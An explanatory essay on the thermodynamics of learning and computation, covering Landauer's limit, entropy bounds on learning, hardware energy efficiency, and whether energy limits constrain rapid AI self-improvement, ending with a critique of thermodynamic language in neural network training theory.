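When the teacher has thousands of weights, an example's label depends only slightly on any one of them. If the student learns online, from one example at a time, each example pushes a given weight in the right direction only slightly more often than in the wrong one. The weight never comes to rest and keeps releasing heat long after the student has stopped improving. The right side of the inequality therefore grows without bound while the left side can't exceed ln 2, so the inequality still holds but gives no useful constraint.

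Goldt and Seifert therefore proved a second inequality, which replaces Q with the excess heat, the heat beyond what it takes to maintain a steady state in which the weights keep fluctuating. They compared Hebbian learning, the perceptron rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake, and AdaTron, which also makes bigger changes when the student was confidently wrong. Hebbian learning took the longest to settle but made the fewest errors in the end. AdaTron failed completely when it pushed the weights too strongly. The best efficiency was about 20% for all three.

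That figure is the product of two fractions. The weights hold only about half the information about the teacher that their energy use would allow, and the answer to a single question carries only about 40% of the information that a weight holds about the matching weight in the teacher. Online Hebbian learning in large networks also never reached an efficiency of 1 in the 2016 memorising task, however slowly the push on the weights built up.

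The 20% figure is based on excess heat, which leaves out steady heat, so it is not a figure for energy use. In this model, the steady heat per weight grows without limit as the network gets larger. *Learning with springs and sticks* (2025) reports another kind of minimum, in a mechanical system that fits data by settling into place. As the system gets smaller, the free energy it releases falls to a plateau, where the system can no longer dissipate energy and so can't learn. This "thermodynamic learning barrier" depends on the dataset and on that type of machine.

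### Keeping up with a changing world

A living cell has to track conditions that change all the time. For a sensor in a steady state, the second law limits the rate at which it gains information to the rate at which it sends entropy into its surroundings. Su, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning*, define efficiency as the first rate divided by the second and find a limit below 1:

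η ≤ 1 − (entropy flow)/Θ.

Θ measures the sensor's activity, which is larger when the sensor changes state more often and when each change exchanges more energy with the surroundings. A sensor can approach perfect efficiency only if its entropy flow is much smaller than its activity. The proof assumes that the sensor and the thing it tracks never change state at the same instant, that what happens next depends only on their current states, and that each change obeys the usual thermodynamic relation between heat and the odds of reversal.

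One of their examples is a protein that tracks whether a chemical outside the cell is scarce or plentiful, powered by ATP, the cell's fuel. If each ATP molecule supplies 4 kT and the chemical's level switches about as often as the protein's slower reactions occur, their formulas give an efficiency of 72%, almost exactly at the limit. If the level switches ten times more slowly, the efficiency rises to 96%, but the protein gains information at about a sixth of the rate. If it switches ten times faster, the efficiency drops to 23% and the limit to 35%.

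### Memory that doesn't help prediction

Some of what a sensor picks up is soon out of date. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, showed that this has an exact price. They consider a system whose state s responds to a changing signal x. The system's memory is the mutual information between s and the current signal, and its predictive power is the mutual information between s and the next signal. When the signal moves on, the average dissipated work is

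W_diss = kT × (memory − predictive power),

with both quantities in nats. The difference is what they call "useless nostalgia".

The derivation starts at the moment the signal changes. The system has not yet moved, so any change in its energy is work. Its free energy changes by the same amount, minus kT times the change in its Shannon entropy given the signal. Subtracting the free energy change from the work therefore leaves kT times the entropy change. This entropy change is the uncertainty about s given the new signal minus the uncertainty given the old one, which equals memory minus predictive power.

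If a signal is 0 or 1 and keeps its value at nine updates in ten, a system that stores the current value perfectly has 1 bit of memory and 0.531 bits of predictive power. The other 0.469 bits are nostalgia, and at room temperature the system dissipates about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules because of them each time the signal updates. This energy rises to kT ln 2 if the signal is a fresh coin toss every time, since the whole bit is then nostalgia, and falls to zero if the signal never changes.

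Dissipated work here can mean a lost chance to extract work, rather than heat. Someone can extract work by using a written record of a signal while the record is still accurate, as Szilard's demon does. If the signal changes after the record has lost contact with it, that work is lost, even though the record doesn't warm up.

Still and colleagues assume that the system starts in equilibrium, stays at one temperature and has no influence on the signal. This last condition excludes learners whose actions affect what they see next. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) notes that the derivation also requires the system's free energy to fall as it settles towards equilibrium. This settling adds dissipation, so over a longer period nostalgia gives only a minimum for the total. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) calculated nostalgia's share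 of the dissipation in some simple models and found that it accounts for all of the dissipation when the environment changes very slowly.

Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must predict to reach maximum energy efficiency. A system without memory has no nostalgia (stored information that does not help predict the future), so energy efficiency alone does not require a system to learn.

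### Learning in order to erase

Knowledge can also save energy. The Landauer limit applies to random bits, and someone who already knows what a memory contains can, in principle, reset it without using energy. In *Learning to erase quantum states*, Zhao, Zhang and Preskill (2026) studied whether learning the contents first saves energy overall.

In their scenario, a source keeps producing copies of the same unknown state of n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The state is one of m possibilities, and the eraser has a list of them with a recipe for preparing each one. The eraser runs a learning algorithm on some of the copies to identify the state and writes the answer into a separate memory. It then runs the algorithm backwards, which restores those copies and clears all the scratch work. Knowing the recipe, it can now run the preparation in reverse on every copy, which leaves them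 all blank. At the end it has to erase the answer, and only this last step has an unavoidable cost:

W = log₂ m × kT ln 2.

The energy required doesn't depend on the number of copies. With a million possible states, the answer takes up about 20 bits, so the energy required is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a thousand copies or a billion. Treating a thousand copies of a 50-qubit state as completely unknown would require energy for 50,000 bits.

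Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning itself has no fundamental minimum energy requirement. This agrees with Goldt and Seifert's result. In the slow limit, their neuron also learns without releasing heat, because ΔS takes the place of the heat that would otherwise be needed. The learner fills up memory, and heat is released later only if that memory is erased for reuse.

The second law allows this saving, but achieving it can take too much computing time. Zhao and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some states are easy to prepare but so hard to identify that no computationally efficient procedure gets near the minimum energy. For these states, the energy any such procedure uses grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

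### Free memory and the limit per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, turned the learning inequality into a limit on bits per joule. Let Z be whatever distinguishes the learner's environment from others it might have been in, X the data that the environment produces, and W the learner's internal state after training. W depends on Z only through the data (given the learner's earlier state), so by the data processing inequality the learner can't gain more bits about Z than about X. The thermodynamic inequality limits the bits about X. Together they give

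bits gained about Z ≤ [ΔS + Q/(kT)]/ln 2.

A learner that works in repeated cycles with the same finite memory can't keep filling it, so ΔS averages out to zero. That leaves Q/(kT ln 2), or at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K, which is the reciprocal of the Landauer limit. Takahashi and Hayashi call the quantity on the left a form of epiplexity, the structure that a learner can extract from data. They say present hardware is far below the limit because of ordinary inefficiencies in algorithms and engineering.

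They also give a counterexample to show what happens without the condition on memory. Suppose that Z consists of n random bits and the learner receives a blank register of n zeros. An XOR operation flips each bit of the register where the matching bit of Z is 1. The register now holds a perfect copy of Z, so the learner has gained n bits. Copying into blank memory is logically reversible and, if done slowly enough, can release arbitrarily little heat, so the number of bits gained per joule has no upper limit.

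The second law still holds because the register's entropy has risen from zero to n bits, so ΔS alone accounts for the gain. But the ratio of bits to joules leaves out ΔS, and clearing the register beforehand took at least n × kT ln 2 of energy. If that work was done elsewhere and nobody counted it, learning seems to require no energy. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore want anyone who reports bits per joule to state which energy flows they counted and how long the process took, since the heat vanishes only in the limit of infinitely slow operation.

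A register filled with random bits instead of zeros can still serve as blank memory if someone keeps a copy of those bits. After the XOR, the register still looks random and its Shannon entropy is still n bits, but anyone with the copy can use it to recover all n bits of Z. Takahashi and Hayashi count what the learner's new state reveals to someone who knows the old one, so by their measure this is a gain of n bits, again for almost no heat. Holding the register's own entropy constant is therefore not enough to guarantee their limit, and the boundary must include the copy too.

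### Bits gained are not skill

Goldt and Seifert's inequality comes closest to a statement about ability, because the information on its left side depends on the student's error rate. It sets the minimum entropy production for a given accuracy but doesn't limit how accurate the student can become. The student with one weight can get its error rate arbitrarily close to zero while producing little more than k ln 2 of entropy, if it learns slowly.

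For most learners, the number of bits stored doesn't determine how well they do. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) illustrates this with three agents that see two random bits in each round. One bit determines the correct action and the other is noise. The first agent stores only the bit that matters, the second stores both, and the third stores only the noise. Djordjevic assumes that each agent performs a fixed number of erasures per round, each at the Landauer limit. Over eight rounds, the first and third agents each dissipate 16 kT ln 2, although the bit the third stores is useless. The second agent dissipates 24 kT ln 2 and knows as much about the correct action as the first. But in new environments with varying amounts of noise, the second agent succeeds only 54% of the time, while the first always succeeds.

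The choice of what to count can also change the answer for a real system. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. The larger one predicts text better, so using it to compress text would save about 0.45 bits more per token. Over a billion tokens, that is 450 million bits. The larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more to train, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. Over ten billion tokens, the gain would be about 1 bit per joule with no additional training. With enough text, the figure could exceed 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule without violating any physical law, because this measure counts what the model learned every time it is used, whereas the thermodynamic limit counts it only once, when the model acquires it.

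Djordjevic also points out that a system that has finished training gains no new bits, so its learning efficiency is zero, however capable it is.

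## Do energy limits rule out rapid self-improvement of AI?

Software improves itself recursively when each improvement also makes it better at finding the next one. People who doubt that AI will do this rapidly sometimes cite the Landauer limit. Arifette and Dabert, two master's students, list it among the constraints that make an intelligence explosion unlikely, because it limits how much computation can be done with the available energy. Whether it restricts AI in practice depends on how far today's computers are from it.

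### Two ways to measure the gap

A model with 10¹² weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of memory. At 300 K, the Landauer limit for erasing that much memory is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, roughly the kinetic energy a mosquito gains by falling two millimetres.

Suppose that training the model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, on hardware that performs 10¹² operations per joule. The run uses 10¹⁴ joules (28 gigawatt-hours), which is 2 × 10²¹ times the thermodynamic minimum for storing the result.

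The assumed efficiency of 10¹² operations per joule is reasonable for current hardware using 16-bit numbers and pessimistic for shorter ones. NVIDIA's peak figures for a 100-megawatt site filled with its Rubin processors work out to 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers, but real training runs fall short of these peaks.

Most of the ratio comes from comparing the energy needed to store an answer with the energy spent working it out, not from inefficient chips. A training run overwrites nearly everything it calculates, so a fairer comparison uses the Landauer limit for all the bits it erases. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the run erases 10²⁹ bits, for which the limit is 3 × 10⁸ joules, or about 80 kilowatt-hours. Actual energy use is 350,000 times higher. The rest of the original ratio, a factor of 6 × 10¹⁵, is the number of bits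 the run erases for every bit of memory in the weights.

The second ratio doesn't depend on the size of the run, since both energies grow with the number of operations, but it does depend on the guess of 1,000 erasures per operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses about 10, because an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. With 10 erasures, the gap is 35 million. Real chips erase many more bits per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that NVIDIA's older H100 processor has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Typically, about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch each cycle. If each switch erases a bit, that makes 15,000 erasures per operation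 and a gap of 23,000.

### Why chips can't reach the limit

Speed is one obstacle to approaching the Landauer limit. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026) points out that the limit assumes infinitely slow operation. The glass bead came close to it only in slow erasures, which took up to 40 seconds, while a transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds.

Reliability needs energy too. A switch keeps its state behind an energy barrier, and thermal noise gets over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. For a barrier of kT ln 2, that is one half. The H100 makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. With barriers of 40 kT, noise would cause some 60 errors every second, and with barriers of 60 kT about one every three months. But 60 kT is nearly 90 times the Landauer limit, and a conventional chip turns almost all of it into heat, because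 it discharges its transistors abruptly. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. (They print the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the slip makes little difference in a range this wide.)

Wires probably use more energy than transistors. Charging and discharging a wire takes CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. With Ho and colleagues' figures for current chips, 240 nanometres of wire at 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes far more, around 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as performing about 500 operations, so designers try to reuse each fetched number many times.

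The physicist David Wolpert and colleagues have derived further costs that would remain even with perfect components. Any device that processes information has some distribution of inputs, Q, that it handles with the least waste. If its inputs actually follow P, the device wastes an additional

kT × [D(P||Q) − D(P′||Q′)],

where P′ and Q′ are the corresponding distributions of outputs and relative entropy is in nats. This is never negative, because relative entropy cannot grow in such a process. Suppose an eraser works best on fair bits but receives bits that are 0 nine times in ten. Every output is 0, so D(P′||Q′) is zero and the waste is 0.531 kT ln 2. Added to the unavoidable 0.469 kT ln 2, this makes one full kT ln 2, the same total that Norton calculated for such a memory.

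Circuits release extra heat for a related reason, which is that each gate acts only on its own few bits. Two copies of a random bit have a joint entropy of one bit, but gates that clear them separately release at least 2 kT ln 2 of heat. These losses are tiny compared with those in today's wires, but they would matter in a computer that already ran close to the Landauer limit.

### A forecast for conventional chips

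Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI combined the practical energy requirements into a forecast. They assumed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit operation, added the energy for at least one wire per switch, and repeatedly drew each uncertain quantity at random from its range. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the results gave a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. Multiplication circuits grow with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 for 16-bit operations, which gave a ceiling about 200 times the efficiency of the H100.

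Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a rate at which chips might approach this ceiling. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes 16 years. The range Ho and colleagues give, 50-fold to 1,000-fold, would take 12 to 21 years.

Since then, hardware has improved mainly by using shorter numbers. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists a Rubin processor's power draw as 2,300 watts. At NVIDIA's peak speeds, that gives 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, only about a quarter more than the H100. With 4-bit numbers, Rubin performs almost nine times as many operations per joule as it does with 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues chose 4 bits as an optimistic assumption, and NVIDIA now advertises training at that precision. Numbers can't get much shorter, because the minimum is one bit. The forecast ceiling is still about 170 times higher than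 Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits and 300 times higher at 4 bits, so no hardware has yet come close enough to test it.

### Reversible computing

The forecast leaves out reversible computers, whose gates keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. Such a machine can run a program, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards to clear the intermediate results. It erases nothing, so the Landauer limit no longer applies to each operation. In principle, the minimum energy for the training run falls from 3 × 10⁸ joules back towards 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, because only the finished weights need new memory.

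This doesn't conflict with Takahashi and Hayashi's limit on bits learned per joule. A reversible machine has no such limit on operations per joule, but every bit it retains still uses a blank bit that someone had to prepare.

A reversible chip also has to move charge slowly. If it charges a wire of resistance R and capacitance C over a time τ much longer than RC, it loses about (RC/τ) × CV² as heat, so taking ten times as long loses a tenth as much. The chip is then ten times slower, so it takes ten chips to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, replacing one chip with ten slow ones would save $2,700 in electricity but add $270,000 in chip costs. Reversible computing makes economic sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power. If Norton is right that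 every step must create several k of entropy to be likely to go forward, reversible computing must also dissipate at least a few kT per step.

Even so, reversible computing weakens any argument that progress in computing must end at the Landauer limit. The essay *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* lists reversible computers as an exception for this reason, but expresses doubt that anyone can make them practical.

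### The brain as a yardstick

Jacob Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues against fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. His argument depends on how close the human brain is to the physical limit of efficiency. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI had matched the brain, and AI might compress decades of that progress into a short time. Hardware has little room left to improve if the brain is already near the limit.

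Cannell takes the second view. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, summarises the claim that the brain is at a physical frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, where improving one means giving up some of another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the brain's energy efficiency about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength and adds the result to others, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a bit, and that most of the energy goes into wiring anyway.

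Rough arithmetic shows how the answers can differ so much. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Over 30 years at 20 watts, that is about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about three times as many as a Rubin processor achieves with 4-bit numbers. At 10 erasures per operation, the Landauer limit allows about 700,000 times the brain's efficiency, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. At 1,000 erasures, it allows 7,000 times the brain's efficiency. Ho and colleagues' ceiling for conventional chips is only about 90 times the brain's efficiency. The brain may therefore be fairly close to the engineering limit for conventional chips but still far from the Landauer limit.

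*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's analysis only on the physics, where it has the better argument. No law of thermodynamics requires moving a bit by charging a wire. Light can also carry signals, which is why Ho and colleagues had to explicitly exclude optical links from their forecast.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, the world's power supply could run many human-level AIs. In the discussion thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant supposes that a human-level AI needs 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain. The world's entire power supply, which the participant puts at under 5 terawatts, could then run at most 250 million of them. The participant presents this as a limit, but 250 million tireless researchers would outnumber the world's scientists many times over. If AI merely matched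 the brain's efficiency, the same power could run 250 billion. The participant also mentions a nearer bottleneck, the number of processors that factories can make.

### Yampolskiy's list of obstacles

Arifette and Dabert take one of their premises from Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which collects reasons why self-improvement might stop. Its brief physical argument is that all software runs on hardware, and the speed of light, quantum noise and energy all limit hardware.

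Software can also limit self-improvement. A program that already plays checkers perfectly can't get better at it. Some problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, others have no fast exact method, so further gains on them must come from more hardware. A system may also be unable to test a successor more intelligent than itself, and small undetected bugs could build up from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy illustrates diminishing returns with a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to itself, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing.

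No conservation law applies to problem-solving ability, so the argument that a self-improving AI would resemble a perpetual motion machine fails. That argument assumes that intelligence is a resource like energy. A computer also draws power from outside and, like Ashby's amplifier, can use it to run tests that give it new information.

Yampolskiy draws a weaker conclusion from the physical limits than Arifette and Dabert do. He grants in his survey that we are probably very far from the upper bounds, and that a system approaching them would look superintelligent to us even though its improvement was finite. Anyone arguing for slow progress therefore has to explain why progress would slow down long before reaching those bounds.

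Takahashi, writing on LessWrong about the limit on bits per joule, acknowledges not offering one either. The post separates inward improvement, which uses existing resources more efficiently, from outward improvement, which acquires more of them. Thermodynamics limits inward improvement, while the speed of light limits outward improvement because a system spread over great distances takes longer to coordinate. Takahashi concludes that efficiency cannot improve forever, but that the thermodynamic limit doesn't directly constrain AI in the near term and a rapid takeoff confined to Earth remains possible.

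### Does a distant ceiling slow the approach?

In the standard equation for growth that levels off, which Ord uses as an example, the limit hardly slows growth until the quantity is a good part of the way to it.

Research productivity falls sooner under other equations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures capability x by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. Research productivity then falls as (1 − x/X)^β, where X is the most that the current approach to AI can reach. Burtsev sets β to 2. A thousandfold improvement out of a possible millionfold is halfway on this scale, and research is then only a quarter as productive as at the start. X isn't a physical limit, because it can rise when someone finds a better approach. But the example shows that the reply "the ceiling is far away" also depends on discoveries not becoming much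 harder to make along the way, which thermodynamics doesn't determine.

### Buying more energy

A limit on operations per joule restricts total computation only if the energy supply is fixed. Ho and colleagues calculate that at their forecast ceiling on efficiency, a year of the world's total energy use would allow about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training used. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. It thinks that share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by another 3,000.

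Companies are already buying more power capacity for AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, and reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts firm orders for 75 gigawatts of equipment that would power AI sites directly instead of through the grid, with about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. It warns that many projects could still run into trouble between order and delivery.

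New power takes years to arrive, however. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, and finds that developers care far more about getting electricity quickly than about its price. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes the delays to the queue for grid connections rather than a shortage of energy. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Developers who get around the queue are much faster. Epoch AI (2025) found that building a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less. These delays are a more serious obstacle to a takeoff within months than the Landauer limit, at least if the takeoff needs many new data centres.

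### Using fewer operations

Better algorithms can improve AI without new power stations. According to S&P Global, researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) has halved roughly every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, compared with 1.4-fold for chip efficiency.

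Nobody knows how far this can go. Forethought estimates a further factor of about 10¹². Five of those orders of magnitude come from assuming that a coming model will use 10²⁹ operations where a human uses 10²⁴. Forethought adds another four to ten for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, but this range is little more than a guess, and Forethought calls the whole exercise a rough research note. Thermodynamics can't provide a firmer number, because the Landauer limit gives the minimum energy for erasing a bit, not the number of bits a learner has to erase.

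### The pace of progress in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for power at one site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The ratio of the two is 1.4, in line with the 40% annual gain in chip efficiency. So most of the growth in computing has come from using more energy rather than using it more efficiently. If this growth continues and algorithms keep improving at their past rate, the effective computing capacity of the largest site will grow about ninefold each year.

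Capabilities have also risen quickly. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's largely software-based tasks it is now growing about tenfold a year. Chips become only 1.4 times as efficient each year, and their efficiency is still hundreds of times below even the ceiling forecast for conventional designs. The thermodynamics of computing therefore doesn't set the current pace of progress.

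Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Progress may have sped up less in other fields.

Growth models that include energy reach a similar verdict. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* derives conditions for capability to become infinite in a finite time. If capability I grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p greater than 1, this happens no later than

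T = I₀^(1−p)/[a(p − 1)],

where I₀ is the starting level. With p = 1.5, a = 1 per year and I₀ = 1, T is two years. A limit on power can prevent this by capping the growth rate at a constant, so that capability rises at most in a straight line. But the constant can be enormous. At the Landauer limit and 300 K, a 100-megawatt site could erase 2.4 × 10²⁸ nats per second, while the framework's unit of capability is one nat of improvement averaged over a set of benchmarks. A cap that high excludes infinity but not an extremely fast rise.

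Burtsev's model treats the role of power more realistically. Self-improvement amplifies itself when better AI speeds up later research by more than the growing difficulty of progress slows it down. More power doesn't directly change that balance, but a shortage can stop developers from deploying what their software would allow. For illustration, Burtsev supposes that AI far beyond human level needs 100 times the computation of human-level AI, and that physical capacity grows by 28% a year. In one scenario, the transition from human-level AI to that higher level would take 12 years if software were the only limit. Hardware adds no delay if developers start with eight times the capacity that human-level AI needs, but if they start with only twice as much, the transition takes about 16 years.

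The delay is much greater in Burtsev's fastest scenario, where software would cover the distance in less than six months. Even with an eightfold head start, capacity growing at 28% a year would take ten years to meet Burtsev's hundredfold requirement, or about two years at the 3.3-fold annual growth of the record sites. That requirement is an assumption, however, and if better algorithms reduced it to eightfold, the existing capacity would be enough to avoid any delay.

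## Is the entropy in theories of neural network training physical entropy?

Some theories of machine learning use terms from thermodynamics, such as temperature, free energy and entropy production, to describe how a network's weights change during training. One of these theories draws a conclusion about explosive growth in intelligence. The entropy in these theories is the Shannon entropy of a distribution over possible weights, not physical entropy, and nothing in the mathematics converts it into joules. The mathematics can still describe training well, so each conclusion has to be checked for whether it depends on physical heat.

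### Training as a moving cloud

Each setting of a model's weights is one point in a space with one dimension per weight. Every point has a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data, so the losses form a landscape. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the point a small step downhill. Finding the exact slope would mean going through all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch:

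new weights = old weights − η × (slope estimated from the batch),

where η is the learning rate. The estimate is the true slope plus an error that averages to zero, so the point jitters as it descends.

For small steps, theorists approximate this with the Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle sliding downhill in a warm fluid:

dθ = −∇Φ(θ) dt + √(2T) dW.

Here θ is the weights, Φ the loss, ∇Φ its slope and dW a random kick. T sets the strength of the kicks and takes the place of temperature, but it is measured in the units of the loss, not kelvins.

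Now imagine thousands of training runs with different starting weights and different batches. Their points form a cloud with density q(θ), and the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the cloud moves:

∂q/∂t = ∇·(q∇Φ) + T∇²q.

The first term carries the cloud downhill, and the second spreads it out like ink in water. Together they move each part of the cloud at the velocity

v = −∇(Φ + T ln q).

The loss pulls the points downhill, while crowding pushes them towards emptier regions. The cloud settles when the two effects balance, at a density proportional to e^(−Φ/T), which is again the Gibbs distribution, with loss in place of energy.

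### Okanohara's speed limit

Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, starts from this equation and defines a free energy,

F = (average loss) − T × H(q),

where H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the cloud in nats. Okanohara then gives the name "entropy production" to the average of |v|², the squared speed of the points, added up over the training run. Call the total Σ.

Moving a little probability from one place to another changes the free energy F by the difference in Φ + T ln q between the two places. The cloud moves down the slope of this quantity at a speed |v| equal to the slope, so F falls at a rate equal to the average of |v|² over the cloud. The total fall in F therefore equals Σ.

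The speed limit comes from the mathematics of moving material at the least cost. Pair each point of the starting cloud with a point of the final cloud, and choose the pairing that makes the average squared distance as small as possible. That minimum is the squared Wasserstein distance, W². A point that covers a distance d in time τ has a squared speed that adds up to at least d²/τ, which it achieves by going straight at constant speed. So

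Σ ≥ W²/τ.

Okanohara calls this the epistemic speed limit. It holds for any path between the two clouds, whatever the algorithm.

For two Gaussian distributions in one dimension, W² is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. The minimum for moving a distribution from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1 in one unit of time is therefore 9 + 0.81 = 9.81. With two units of time, the minimum is half as much.

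Actual training usually uses up more free energy than the minimum. Suppose the loss is 2.5(θ − 3)² and T is 0.05. After one unit of time, the cloud has a mean of 2.98 and a spread of 0.1, and its free energy has fallen by 24.9. That is about two and a half times the minimum, because the cloud moves quickly down the steep part of the slope and then slowly.

### How close to optimal is training?

Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, had used the same inequality to ask whether networks train as fast as they could. Without noise, the entropy production multiplied by the temperature equals the drop in training loss. For a single network, W² is simply the squared straight-line distance between the initial and final weights. The minimum training time is then

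τ ≥ (distance moved)²/(drop in loss).

They trained small image-recognition networks on up to 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used all the pictures at every step and very low learning rates, to stay close to the continuous equation. In a short early phase, the loss fell steeply and by a large fraction, while the weights moved little and accuracy hardly changed. After that, the training time stayed within a roughly constant factor of the minimum, and the factor didn't grow with the number of pictures. The weights also moved along fairly straight paths.

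Seroussi and colleagues describe this as optimal up to a constant factor, but "optimal" here refers only to speed. They hold the starting weights, the final weights and the drop in loss fixed, and ask whether another route between them would be faster. A different architecture or better data might lead to much better final weights. The networks trained on 5,000 pictures reached a test accuracy of only 47%, even though their training was nearly optimal in this sense.

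The minimum time also depends on the scale of the loss, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the weights move ten times as fast and cuts the minimum time to a tenth. This stops working when the steps become too large for the continuous equation to hold, but we can't tell from the speed limit when that happens.

### A cost without joules

Okanohara notes in a footnote that the paper's entropy production differs from the thermodynamic quantity defined through heat exchange with a bath. The sequel, *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026), adds that linking the theory's entropy production to physical entropy production, or even to computation, requires a separate model.

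In Goldt and Seifert's neuron, the weights are physical objects that exchange heat with their surroundings. The weights of a language model are numbers in a computer's memory, and software chooses the random batches. Repeating a training run on a chip that needs half the energy per operation halves the electricity use but leaves Σ unchanged. Copying a trained model onto new machines moves the weights from random values to trained ones, across the same Wasserstein distance as training, but uses a tiny fraction of the energy. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) draw an analogy between Landauer's principle and the way training discards noise and keeps useful features, but they call making it quantitative for practical training an open problem.

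The distance isn't a reliable measure of learning either. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their total input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) explains that multiplying all of such a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change its effect on the network. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 has the same effect as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. The squared distance between the two settings is 81 + 0.81 = 81.81, over eight times as much as in the Gaussian example, although the network has learned nothing. The distance grows without limit as the multiplier increases.

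*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that rescaling a ReLU network's weights changes how gradient descent behaves, even when the network still computes the same function. With the same learning rate, a small step from weights of 10 and 0.1 changes a neuron's output about 50 times as much as a step from 1 and 1. The distance between weight settings therefore matters for predicting how a particular algorithm will move. But that distance depends on how the programmer parameterizes the network, whereas the heat a gas releases doesn't depend on the coordinates a physicist uses to describe it.

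### Noise that isn't thermal

The Langevin equation is only an approximation, even as a description of how weights move. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) lists the conditions noise must meet to count as a temperature in the theory of how systems escape from one valley of a landscape to another. The noise must be equally strong in all directions and at every point, and it must lead to the Gibbs distribution. The paper finds that none of the effective temperatures researchers have defined for SGD qualifies.

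SGD's noise comes from differences between batches, so it depends on the weights. According to Huang and Deng, it tends to be strongest in the steepest directions and to fade in flatter regions. It sometimes causes large jumps in the weights, though researchers disagree about why. The weights can also keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, whereas in thermal equilibrium there is no net circulation.

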